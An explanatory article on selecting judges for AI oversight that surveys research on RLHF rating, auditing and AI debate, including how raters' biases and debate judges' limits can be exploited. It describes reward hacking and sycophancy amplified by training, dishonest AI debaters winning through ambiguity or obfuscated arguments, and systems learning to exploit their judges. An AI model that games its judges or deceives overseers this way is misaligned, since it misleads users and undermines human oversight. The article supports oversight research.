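# Choosing human judges for AI oversight when expertise and impartiality conflict

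## What do human judges do in AI oversight, and what makes a good one?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means people checking what AI systems do and correcting them. In several oversight methods, a person gives the final verdict, and that person is the judge, whatever their job title. A judge might compare two answers from a chatbot, pick the winner of a debate between two AI systems, or decide whether a developer's safety claims hold up. Judging gets harder as AI systems take on work that few people could check for themselves. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for methods of supervising AI on tasks that people cannot assess unaided.

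Choosing a judge is hard because the people who know most about a question often have a stake in it or a settled view of it, while people with neither may be unable to follow the evidence. Suppose a man who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks a chatbot whether he can take ibuprofen for a sore knee. The chatbot replies that a few days of it will do no harm as long as he eats first. This is wrong, because ibuprofen raises the risk of serious bleeding in people on warfarin, with or without food. The developer maintains that its model's medical advice is safe, and a patients' group disputes this. One candidate to judge the dispute is a haematologist, a specialist in blood disorders, who earns consulting fees from the developer. The other is a retired bus driver with no medical training and no tie to either side. Disputes of this sort already reach the courts. *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly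 killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (CBS News, 2026) reports a case accusing OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence and failing to safeguard people who seek health advice.

### Rating answers and auditing developers

A rater sees two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. For the warfarin question, one answer might reassure the man and the other tell him to avoid ibuprofen and ask a pharmacist for an alternative. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns such choices into training. Developers first fit a reward model, a second program that gives every answer a score, so that the gap between two scores reproduces how often raters preferred one answer to the other. In the widely used version that Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, set out, the probability that raters prefer answer y to answer z is

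P(y beats z) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(z))),

where r is the score. A lead of one point means that raters pick that answer about 73% of the time. The developers then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score higher, with a penalty for straying too far from its original behaviour. At this stage the chatbot earns its reward from an imitation of the raters, on answers that no rater has seen.

Developers increasingly use AI systems for part of the rating as well, to reduce cost and variability, according to *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026). In constitutional AI, for example, a language model compares answers under a written set of principles. *Alignment Plausibility* (2026), which concerns AI in healthcare, points out that each such step adds a stand-in, because the judging model stands in for the values people care about and the reward model then imitates the judging model.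 Human judges are still needed to write the principles and check whether the judging model applies them properly.

Auditors have a broader task. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines it as rigorous third-party verification of leading developers' claims about safety and security, and evaluation of their systems and practices against relevant standards. The definition also requires deep access to non-public information. If the chatbot's developer claimed to have tested its model on thousands of questions about drug interactions, an auditor would read the test records, put new questions to the model and interview the staff. Brundage and colleagues want auditing organisations that are both independent of the developer and deeply expert.

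Auditors can also monitor a single AI system at work. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) studies arrangements in which automated filters flag an AI system's suspicious actions and a person confirms the suspicion before anyone takes a step with serious downsides. AISI's *Cognitive Science* agenda identifies two problems. Auditors find it hard to stay attentive because almost everything they see is harmless, and they will often be unfamiliar with the code they review.

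### Debate and consultancy

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a game for training AI systems that know more than their judge. It runs as follows:

1. Two AI systems receive the same question, such as whether the man can take ibuprofen.
2. Each states an answer. They may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which system gave the most true and useful information.
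5. One system's win is the other's loss, and training pushes each to win as often as possible.

After training, developers can skip the debate and use only the opening answer, because a system that has learned to defend its answers against a strong opponent should start with one it can defend.

Debate between AI systems assumes that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues called this an empirical claim and illustrated it with a choice of holiday destination. One system proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped at the objection would have wrongly chosen Alaska, but the judge needed no knowledge of passports to follow the exchange. The full case for either place would involve many more considerations,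 but if both sides choose their best moves, a single line of objection and reply is evidence about how the rest would have gone.

Their counting example shows more exactly why a lie is hard to sustain. Suppose one system misstates how many prime numbers lie below some enormous number. It must also state the count for each half of the range, and at least one of those counts must also be false. The opponent points to that half, and the halving continues until the two disagree about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check. If both debaters play perfectly, a judge limited to quick (polynomial-time) checks can settle any problem in the complexity class PSPACE, which contains the problems a computer could solve with a modest amount of memory but perhaps an astronomical amount of time. Without an opponent, the same judge can settle only problems in NP, those whose answers come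 with a proof short enough to check.

The judge in the 2018 paper's experiment was a small image classifier, not a human. When it saw six randomly chosen pixels of a handwritten digit, it named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When an honest program and a lying one took turns choosing the pixels, each having committed to a digit beforehand, the honest program won 88.9% of the time. This fell to 74.4% when the liar could change its answer along the way. However, neither program could fake a pixel. The judge of a medical argument has that protection only if they can look at something comparable, such as the leaflet in the warfarin box.

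Irving and colleagues worried most about whether people could judge debates as their proposal required. They pointed to belief bias, the tendency to assess an argument by what one already believes instead of by its logic. According to AISI, OpenAI's later studies with people found that dishonest debaters could win with ambiguous language or with arguments whose flaws were hard to find. Newer versions of debate try to give the judge less to decide. In the version that *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) describes, the debaters repeatedly narrow the dispute to a smaller sub-problem, and the judge decides only the last one. That would suit the bus driver, who might be able to decide whether a leaflet warns against ibuprofen. It is less suited to deciding whether the model's medical advice is safe overall, which depends on weighing many partial findings against each other.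 In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) doubt that existing debate protocols have a good way to combine evidence when the uncertainties are correlated.

Experimenters usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer, which may be wrong, and the judge decides whether to accept it. A consultant defending the ibuprofen reply could dwell on the short course and the meal beforehand, and nobody would mention bleeding unless the judge did. Comparing the two methods therefore lets experimenters measure what an opponent adds.

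### Qualities that come apart

Expertise here means the ability to assess a question unaided. It depends on both the person and the question, so the haematologist has it for questions about warfarin but might have none for questions about the model's training code.

Impartiality means having no stake, loyalty or fixed belief that pulls the verdict to one side regardless of the evidence. Consulting fees are an obvious threat to it, but beliefs can also bias a judge. Shapira and colleagues suggest that a rater who shares a user's misconception will tend to favour the answer that repeats it. They conjecture that RLHF produces more sycophancy, meaning agreement with users' false beliefs, when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. A bus driver who had taken ibuprofen with warfarin for years without harm could be just as partial as a paid consultant when judging advice about combining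 the two drugs.

Perceived neutrality is how impartial a judge looks to the people affected, and it can differ from how impartial the judge is. The haematologist may follow the evidence scrupulously and still look paid off, while the bus driver looks impartial despite having a fixed belief.

Persuadability is how far a judge's verdict moves in response to argument, sound or not, and it is not clearly a strength or a weakness. Debate is pointless if no argument can change the judge's mind, but if any fluent argument can, the better talker wins. A good debate judge moves further for good arguments than for bad ones, and neither a credential such as a medical degree nor a lack of financial conflicts guarantees that.

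The final quality is legitimacy, the judge's standing to decide. A judge has legitimacy in fact if people accept the verdict, and in principle if they have reason to accept it. People might accept a popular television doctor's verdict without having good reason to, and a careful panel that nobody has heard of could deserve acceptance but not get it.

How much each quality matters depends on the job. The public rarely learns who rated a chatbot's answers, so it matters much less that a rater appears neutral than that the ratings are accurate. An audit is supposed to give outsiders grounds for confidence, so an auditor they distrust has partly failed even when the findings are correct.

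### Noise, systematic error and training

A judge's systematic errors do far more damage than noise, because they lean the same way each time. Noise, such as a slip of attention, averages out over many judgments. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists preferences for longer answers and for fluent but wrong answers among the common faults in rating data.

Suppose raters score the safety of the ibuprofen reply out of ten, and each score is off by about two points at random. The average of a hundred independent scores will be off by only about 0.2. If every rater also adds a point for a confident tone, the average will be one point too high no matter how many raters there are. In *Human Supervision as an Information Bottleneck*, Rodriguez Dominguez (2026) proves more generally that a model which learns only from human signals keeps some error however much data it receives. The proof assumes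 that the model raters like best is never the most correct one, which already grants most of the conclusion. The paper's more useful point is that an outside source of information, such as running a program to see whether it works, can reduce this remaining error when more ratings cannot.

Training against a judge makes systematic error worse, because it rewards the model for answers that exploit the error. In the idealised account that Shapira and colleagues analyse, training multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is again the reward and β the strength of the training, and then rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose the chatbot at first gives the reassuring reply one time in five and the cautious reply otherwise, and the raters' bias towards reassurance gives the reassuring reply a reward one point higher. With that bias unchanged, the reassuring reply makes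 up about 40% of the output at β = 1 and about 83% at β = 3.

To find out how common such leans are, Shapira and colleagues added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them with public reward models. Agreement earned the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. They then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of answers grew, the kept answer agreed with the false belief more often on questions where agreement had scored higher, and less often on the others. So selecting the answers a judge scores highest can also favour the truth, if the judge leans that way. The scores came from reward models and not directly from people, so part of the lean may come from errors in how the models imitate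 their raters.

Noise in ratings is harder for a model to exploit than bias, because it doesn't consistently favour any type of answer. But a reward model fitted to few ratings will contain chance errors that training can exploit too. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites work by Gao and colleagues in which optimising against an imperfect learned reward could lower a model's true performance. It also suggests that working conditions may systematically shift raters' states, and with them their labels. Tiredness is noise when it strikes raters at random, but it becomes a source of bias when a shift pattern tires all of them by the same point in the task.

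Expert judges have this problem too. Bowkis and colleagues argue that optimising a system for human approval concentrates its mistakes among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. A haematologist would spot the ibuprofen reply, so training against haematologists should remove it, but the mistakes that haematologists miss would remain. Judge hacking is when an AI system wins through a judge's predictable errors instead of by being right. It can happen with any judge whose errors are predictable, including an expert.

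### Who judges well?

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) treated how to choose judges as a question to study by experiment. They described debate as an amplifier that could help a strong judge overcome biases and gaps in reasoning but make a weak judge's faults worse. They suggested, only as an intuition, that a threshold of ability might separate the two outcomes, and they did not know whether most people are above or below it.

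Irving and Askell put seven questions to social scientists. How well does a randomly chosen, untrained person judge? Can researchers tell good judges from bad ones, ideally without already knowing the right answers? Does the skill carry over from one subject to another? Can training improve it? The other three are which questions people answer more reliably, whether limits on the style of debate make judging easier, and how groups might do better than individuals. Irving and Askell hoped this research might find "superjudges", by analogy with the superforecasters of Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, amateurs who predicted world events better than many professionals.

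In a note to the second question, they warned that knowing a subject well and judging debates about it well may be different abilities. They cited evidence that expertise reduces bias, but also evidence that expert political forecasters may do worse than non-experts. The third question depends on the same distinction. Knowledge of blood disorders doesn't help with contract law, but skill at weighing arguments might transfer, and if it did, a good lay judge would be useful across many disputes.

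Irving and Askell's informal trials show another way a lay judge can fail. In a debate on theoretical computer science, the lay judge misunderstood the question and picked the liar, and the honest expert never noticed the misunderstanding. In a second debate, the judge could ask questions throughout, and everyone who judged it identified the honest side. Two trials among colleagues are weak evidence, and Irving and Askell did not present them as data. But the first judge's error did not come from partiality, and a chance to ask what the question meant might have prevented it.

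*AI alignment is a human problem*, which Irving co-wrote with Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, names five bottlenecks in human supervision. One is biased and context-sensitive judgment. *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, also by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, gives examples from psychology: an irrelevant extra option can change which of two others people prefer, and an initial number can skew their estimates. A second bottleneck is plural and contested values, as when the patients' group and the developer agree on the odds of a bleed but disagree about what odds are acceptable. A third is limited attention and throughput, since nobody can read every chatbot reply. A fourth is limited counterfactual reasoning, which a judge would need to say what the man would have done without the chatbot's advice. The fifth is expertise-limited verification, the bus driver's difficulty.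 Appointing the haematologist eases that difficulty, but a haematologist has no special authority over what risk patients should accept. Appointing one also makes throughput worse, because haematologists are scarce and their time is expensive.

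## How well do non-experts judge debates between AI systems?

Non-experts judge debates well when they lack only a text that the debaters can quote to them, but results are weaker and less consistent when they lack the skill to assess the subject. Most experiments with human judges date from 2022 to 2024, when AI systems argued so poorly that some researchers used people as debaters instead. Studies from 2025 and 2026 used much stronger AI debaters, but often used AI judges as well.

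### Debates about short stories

The early experiments mostly used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, many of them science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. These questions suit debate research because the researchers have an answer key and nobody can work out the answers from general knowledge. Each experiment kept one right and one wrong option per question, so a guess would be right half the time.

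Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired 14 writers to argue for answers to questions about a story. The writers argued for the right answer about half the time and for the wrong one otherwise. Each argument could be up to 500 characters long and came with up to three quotations from the story. The judges were 194 crowd workers who had 90 seconds to look through the story. For each question, a judge had the story alone, the story and the quotations, or all three. Judges did worst with the story alone and best with the story and quotations. Adding the arguments did not improve their performance further, and judges who reported reading them did no better than those who reported ignoring them.

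The writers had worked independently, so nobody had replied to a misleading argument. A follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), added written rebuttals. The researchers also kept only the better half of 32 trial judges and allowed five minutes per judgment. Judges chose correctly 74.8% of the time with the story and quotations, 72.8% when they also had the opening arguments, and 72.2% after the rebuttals, but these differences were not statistically significant. Judges could also abstain. When the researchers changed the incentives so that it paid to abstain unless at least 75% sure, wrong answers fell to between 13% and 14%, with or without arguments.

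In both experiments, a judge who was quick enough could look for the answer in the story. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), judges couldn't see the story. They saw only what the debaters wrote and the passages they quoted, which the software marked as genuine. The 19 participants, who took turns debating and judging, came from New York University, and 12 were undergraduates on its debate team. Judges could question both sides and decide when to stop. They picked the right answer in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies, in which one person argued for a single answer that was wrong half the time. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with four for consultancies.

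The judges stated probabilities too, and earned a score of

S = log₂(p) − 0.05t,

where p is the probability they finally gave to the right answer and t is the number of times they chose to continue. A judge who says 50% and stops at once scores −1. After two extra rounds, 90% on the right answer scores about −0.25, but 90% on the wrong answer scores about −3.4. The average was −0.89 in debates and −1.24 in consultancies. A judge of consultancies would therefore have scored better by declaring even odds at the start, despite being right three times in four. Part of the reason is that judges tended to be overconfident after hearing one side.

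Michael and colleagues did not test quotations without arguments, the condition that had worked best for Parrish and colleagues. Some of the benefit of debate may therefore have come from two opposed people choosing what to quote. The amount of text doesn't explain the benefit, since judges saw more of the story in consultancies (5.8%) than in debates (3.5%).

The researchers found that in 46% of the debates judges got wrong, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence. In 38% the judge had overlooked a clear argument from the honest side, in 25% the judge had stopped after a single round, and in 17% the judge had misread the question. A debate could have more than one of these problems. In 52% of the consultancies judges got wrong, by contrast, the judge never got a dishonest consultant to reveal the key passage. Judges also varied a lot in accuracy, and the best two made no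 mistakes in the 36 debates they judged between them.

When GPT-4 argued in place of humans, debate lost its advantage over consultancy, with judges right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. As a consultant, GPT-4 rarely persuaded judges of wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer, compared with 60% when a human consultant did. When GPT-4 argued for the right answer, they were right only 74% of the time.

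In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got better arguments out of AI systems. GPT-4 Turbo drafted 16 versions of each argument, and a program kept the one it rated most persuasive. The judges were 21 annotators, selected from 30 because they agreed with one another and explained their verdicts well. Without seeing the story, they answered 88% of questions correctly after a debate and 78% after a consultancy, while people who saw only the question and the two options got 60%. Judges were more accurate when they were confident. They held their debate verdicts with at least 75% confidence on 65% of the questions, and were right on 94% of those.

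In a separate part of the study, which used AI judges, the judge became more accurate when debaters were more persuasive but less accurate when consultants were. When an honest debater and a dishonest one argued against each other, being more persuasive helped the honest one more. This supports Irving and colleagues' assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie, at least where the debaters can quote a text.

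Michael and colleagues succeeded where the earlier experiments had failed. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that they credited longer debates, judges who could not read the story at all, and judges who could ask questions. The questions now look unimportant, because Khan and colleagues found that judges were equally accurate whether they took part in the debate or read a finished transcript. Withholding the story probably mattered most, because a judge who can consult the source has less to gain from a debate about it.

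### Missing information and missing skill

These experiments are versions of a design called sandwiching, which the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. In this design, an AI model knows more than a non-expert but less than an expert. The non-expert works with the model, without the expert's help, and researchers measure how close the result comes to the expert's. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran an early version in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. People who chatted with an unreliable AI assistant did better than the assistant alone and better than they had done unaided.

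In the story experiments, the "expert" is simply someone who has the text.

| Experiment | Debaters | Judges | Question only | Consultancy | Debate | Full text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | Not measured | 74% | 84% | 92.5% (estimate) |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | Not measured | 80% | 78% | 92.5% (estimate) |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | People | 60% | 78% | 88% | At least 89% |
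| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |

Human judges in the study by Khan and colleagues came within about a point of the lower bound for people who had the text. These judges were able to understand a science-fiction story and lacked only information, which a debater could quote to them. Quotations may not help a judge who lacks skill. If the bus driver judging the warfarin dispute has never seen the leaflet in the box, a debater can quote its warning about ibuprofen and he will understand it. But if the dispute is about whether a trial properly accounted for the patients' ages, he could read the whole trial report and still not know who was right.

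Khan and colleagues recognised this limit and a second one, which was that their debates relied on quotations the judges could trust to be genuine. Without that check, a dishonest debater could have made up a different story in which the wrong answer was right, and the judge could not have found out. Khan and colleagues expected useful forms of debate to depend on evidence that someone can verify, such as trusted sources or experimental data.

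### When the judge has the same information

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate on nine tasks in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro was the debater, and AI models of varying strength were the judges. In three tasks, the debaters could read an article that the judge could not. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic and college-level science, the judge and debaters had the same information, so any gap between them was in ability.

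Debate beat consultancy throughout. When an article was hidden from the judge, every judge except the weakest also did better with debate than alone, but all of them did better still when they could read the article. When no article was hidden, debate's advantage over answering alone mostly disappeared. On the text-only tasks without a hidden article, GPT-3.5 gained from debate, Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant gain, and the weakest judge did worse than it did alone. Gemini 1.5 Pro also did worse with debate than alone when it judged copies of itself, although that result is weak evidence about overseeing a stronger system.

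Kenton and colleagues pointed out that consultancy is easy to beat because the experimenters make the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time. They therefore looked separately at cases where the AI system argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. In these cases, judges accepted a consultant's wrong answers about as readily as its right ones. In a debate, they rejected many more of the wrong answers, but also some right ones. For training, rejecting more wrong answers is worth losing some right ones, since approving a wrong answer teaches the system to give more like it.

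These judges were AI models standing in for people, and they had no training in judging debates. A team at New York University used human judges and tried to create a gap in skill between them and the AI systems by choosing people who could not program. The judges saw a short piece of code, an input and two possible outputs, and had to say which output the code would produce. AI systems argued for both outputs in debates and for one in consultancies, and the judges could search the web. The team ran two pilots, each with five judges, ten debates and ten consultancies. All the judges had worked on the experiments by Khan and colleagues.

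The pilots did not settle the question, because the AI systems were not good enough at defending wrong answers. GPT-4 Turbo argued too clumsily for false outputs on easy problems. On harder ones, Claude 3 Opus made so many mistakes that even its arguments for the right output were unreliable. Judges of consultancies did so well that an opponent would have had little deception to expose. The team dropped the project in that form but did not count this as evidence against debate. The judges also opened fewer than one website per session on average, though they could have asked both systems what to look up.

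By 2026, AI systems could debate competently. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) used a version of debate in which one system proposes a solution and a second, the critic, decides whether to agree, so neither system has to defend an answer it thinks is wrong. The tasks were programming problems and abstract logic puzzles, and the judge was again a weaker AI model that saw the whole problem. Elasky and colleagues scored judges by macro-F1, which averages how well they handle correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge cannot do well by approving everything.

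In three of five pairings of debater and judge, a critic improved the score by 7 to 16 points. In the other two, it made no difference. The debater was better than the judge at solving the problems in all five pairings, so a general gap in ability did not predict success. The critic also had to be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. In the two pairings without gains, it was about as good as the judge or slightly worse.

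A better critic is not enough if the judge accepts its objections without checking them. Where debate worked, the judges checked the critic's objections, for example by working through an input on which the proposed program was supposed to fail. Where it didn't, they tended to summarise what each side had said. In one of the pairings where debate didn't work, researchers reviewed a set of correct verdicts and found that the judge had done its own checking in 67–82% of those reached without a critic, but in only 16–31% of those reached with one. Adding a critic thus seems to have made the judge less careful.

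Elasky and colleagues could not show how much each condition matters on its own, because they had only five pairings and the weak critics and careless judges appeared together. They present their rule as a hypothesis. They also found that nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first message, and that further rounds of argument changed very few verdicts. Earlier results also showed that extra rounds and questions from the judge made little difference. An answer and one independent critique may be enough for a single verdict, though longer exchanges could still be useful in training.

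### Flaws that nobody can find

Some of the most serious doubts about debate come from experiments that OpenAI ran in 2019 and 2020. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates between people about physics puzzles that need little mathematics but are easy to get wrong. One puzzle is what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble melts. (It stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water.) The researchers wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after ten minutes' reading. The early, free-form debates were unreliable even when very able and motivated judges spent about an hour on them.

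Dishonest debaters dodged questions and drew attention away from weak points. When the rules forced them to defend a specific claim, they relied on ambiguity. "The iceberg's displacement" might include the air bubble in one part of an argument and exclude it in another, and each part would sound correct by itself. The researchers responded with a form of cross-examination in which a debater could question a copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate. The copy had no access to later arguments, so it could not choose the meaning that suited them. With human debaters, the researchers had to approximate the copy, for instance by replaying the debate from an earlier round.

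Cross-examination seemed to help with ambiguity, but it did not solve what Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, call the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater gives an argument so long that neither debater knows where its flaw is. The honest debater knows the conclusion is wrong, but can only reply that some step must be wrong.

Suppose an AI system defends the ibuprofen advice with a chain of 200 claims about doses, blood levels and trial results. Exactly one claim is false, which is enough to invalidate the conclusion. The system's opponent has good reason to think the advice is dangerous but cannot tell which claim is false. The judge has time to check ten claims picked at random, which gives a 5% chance of finding the false one. If the judge initially thought the argument was equally likely to contain one false claim or none, finding nothing wrong in ten claims would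 raise the probability that it is sound only to about 51%. The judge would need to check 180 claims for a 90% chance of finding the flaw.

If the judge ruled for any debater who insists there is a flaw somewhere in the other side's argument, a dishonest debater could win by insisting this about any long and sound argument. The judge also can't simply distrust long arguments, because honest arguments on hard questions are often long too.

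This undermines the halving strategy in Irving and colleagues' prime-counting example, which works only if the honest system knows which half to attack. Barnes and Christiano describe a very large number that a quick test shows to have prime factors, without revealing them. A dishonest debater claims that the number has no factors below some value X and none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but the opponent can't tell which without knowing roughly where the factors lie, and no fast method for finding them is known.

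The researchers thought a judge could probably see through that trick. But they found they could build arguments with the same weakness, and no obvious sign of dishonesty, for every physics question they had been studying. To build one, a debater chooses a supporting claim that would probably be true if the answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. The debater then argues for that claim in the same way, and continues until there are enough plausible but uncertain claims to support almost anything.

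Part of the problem is the judge's lack of expertise. Specialists often reach a justified conclusion quickly because they have concepts and experience that laypeople don't. To convince a layperson, they may have to break each concept into many smaller steps, and an error could go unnoticed in any of them. A judge who already understands the concepts can follow a shorter argument. Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions could not be justified by arguments short or robust enough for debate to verify.

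A later theoretical paper, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), proposes a protocol that is meant to spare the honest debater from having to locate the flaw. One system breaks the problem into smaller claims, and the other estimates how likely each claim is to be true without having to solve it. The result is mathematical and doesn't show whether people could judge such debates well.

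### How much a judge still needs to know

Recent experiments have tested debates on material other than hidden stories and found smaller gains. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found that debates about unfamiliar science and technology raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Their experiments had 507 participants in all. Judges with strong prior beliefs are another difficulty, although *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that they still did better with debate than with consultancy.

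Researchers have also begun to train AI systems through debate instead of only prompting existing ones to argue. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) compared this with ordinary reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI model rates the answers. With ordinary training, the judge's accuracy eventually collapsed as the system learned to exploit the judge. Debate training prevented this collapse, though accuracy levelled off below what training on verified answers achieved. The result supports using debate to keep systems from exploiting the judge, but the tasks had answers that the researchers could check. Carro and colleagues cite another experiment in which debaters trained on mathematics with a weaker AI judge became more accurate but also learned to exploit the judge.

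The evidence suggests that debate judges must be able to check the claim on which the two sides finally disagree, even if they could not answer the original question themselves. Checking a quotation from a leaflet takes only ordinary reading, but checking a claim about a program requires the judge to trace what the program does with a given input. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) found that human judges tended to be more accurate when they relied on physical or concrete details of a case, although the sample was small and such reasoning did not protect them from bias.

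If the debaters' disagreement was mainly about how a trial had counted minor bleeds, the bus driver would have to rely on whichever side explained it more convincingly. A pharmacist with no tie to the developer could probably follow that dispute, and would need fewer terms explained than the driver. The haematologist could check more claims than either of them. But if the AI critic is no better than she is at telling safe from dangerous advice, the findings of Elasky and colleagues give little reason to expect a debate to improve her verdict.

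## How far do prior beliefs and persuasive style sway a judge?

A judge can go wrong by moving too little in response to sound evidence, or by moving too much in response to an argument with nothing in it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief, shows the difference. In terms of odds, it is

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio,

where the likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false.

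Suppose the bus driver has taken ibuprofen with warfarin for years and initially thinks the chatbot's advice is four times as likely to be safe as dangerous. The patients' group then presents a hospital study whose results would be 20 times as likely if the advice were dangerous than if it were safe. His odds on danger should rise from 1:4 to 5:1, a probability of 83%. If he dismisses most of the study and treats its results as only twice as likely if the advice were dangerous, his odds rise to just 1:2, or 33%, and he still rules for the developer.

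A second judge starts at even odds that the advice is safe. The developer's side gives a polished speech about how advanced the model is. It would have given the same speech if the advice were unsafe, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and her odds should not change. If the speech impresses her enough that she treats the ratio as 4, she ends up 80% sure that the advice is safe.

Both judges approve dangerous advice, so replacing the stubborn judge with the open-minded one doesn't help. The driver's starting belief alone didn't cause his error, since he would have reached the right verdict if he had given the study its proper weight. A prior belief does most harm when it changes how a judge weighs the evidence. Experimenters can detect both a judge who starts wrong and stays wrong and one who is talked out of a correct verdict by recording verdicts before and after an argument.

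### Judges with a settled view

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* reports a study whose judges were 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, chosen from 650 candidates. They assessed claims from a set of 121 that experts had checked against journal articles. The judges gave a verdict and a confidence level, questioned one or two copies of GPT-4o over three rounds, and then judged again. The study covered 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

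A mainstream outlook did not mean knowing the answers. Someone who believes in masks can still be wrong about whether homemade cloth ones work less well than surgical ones. The two groups began with similar accuracy:

| Judges | Debate, before and after | Consultancy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

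Mainstream judges were 15.2 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy. For sceptics the difference was 4.7 points, which was not statistically significant. The test of whether debate's advantage differed between the groups was also inconclusive (p = 0.13), so these results don't establish that debate does more for people with mainstream views. Debate raised accuracy by about seven points in both groups, but the effect of a lone consultant differed between them.

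When judges began with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one, mainstream judges gave up the right answer in about 60% of sessions and sceptics in 39%. When judges began with the wrong answer and the consultant argued for the right one, mainstream judges switched to the right answer in 78% of sessions and sceptics in 72%. Sceptics therefore accepted corrections almost as readily as mainstream judges and were misled much less often, as a good judge should be. Each figure comes from only 40 to 76 sessions, so this is only weak evidence that some distrust of a lone adviser is useful.

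Hearing an opponent gave mainstream judges much of that protection. They switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of consultancies but only 8.6% of debates. Debate seems to have done less to correct wrong answers that judges held firmly. Among judges who began wrong and were at least 70% confident, a third switched to the right answer after a debate, compared with 42% after a consultancy, a difference that could easily be chance.

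The judges' confidence was also a poor guide to whether they were right. The researchers measured it with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability a judge states and what turns out to be true. Lower is better, and a judge who always says 50% scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.335 after consultancies, which is worse than always saying 50%, and 0.231 after debates, which is only slightly better.

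The conference version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* adds claims about climate change. Debate beat consultancy by 4 to 10 points across the two topics.

The researchers also tested AI judges told to play people with the participants' backgrounds and beliefs. After debates, these judges reached 78.5% accuracy, higher than the human participants. But when the researchers reran the human sessions with such judges, the AI verdicts after debates matched the human ones only about two-thirds of the time. An AI system playing a sceptic may therefore be a decent judge without reliably reproducing a real sceptic's verdicts.

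### Deferring to the system under review

The consultant in the COVID-19 experiment was wrong about half the time by design. A real AI system is usually right, and a judge who knows this has a reason to defer to it. Judges in the experiment were right in 84% of the sessions with a correct consultant and 37% of those with a wrong one. If the consultant had been right 70% of the time, and judges had treated it the same way, their overall accuracy would have been about 70%, the same as with debate. But they would still have misjudged most of the cases in which the consultant was wrong, which are the cases oversight is meant to catch.

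Bowman and colleagues found that people who chatted with an unreliable assistant beat both the assistant and their own unaided efforts. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) argue that deference helps to explain this result. They re-examined the transcripts for MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions on many subjects. People who answered correctly had sent the assistant an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly, and people did best when they sent none. The pattern also appeared in a replication with a stronger model. It did not appear for questions about long stories, which nobody could have answered from prior knowledge.

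Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants answered when they knew the answer and copied the assistant when they didn't. They claim only that this strategy probably contributed to the result. People who know the answers to 40% of a set of four-option questions and guess the rest would get 55% right. If the assistant is right 70% of the time on every kind of question, people who copy it instead of guessing would get 82%. That is better than they or the assistant would do alone, even if they never examine its arguments. On questions so hard that they know none of the answers, their accuracy drops to the assistant's 70% and they accept all its mistakes. The evidence from message counts is indirect, because people probably also talk longer about questions they find hard.

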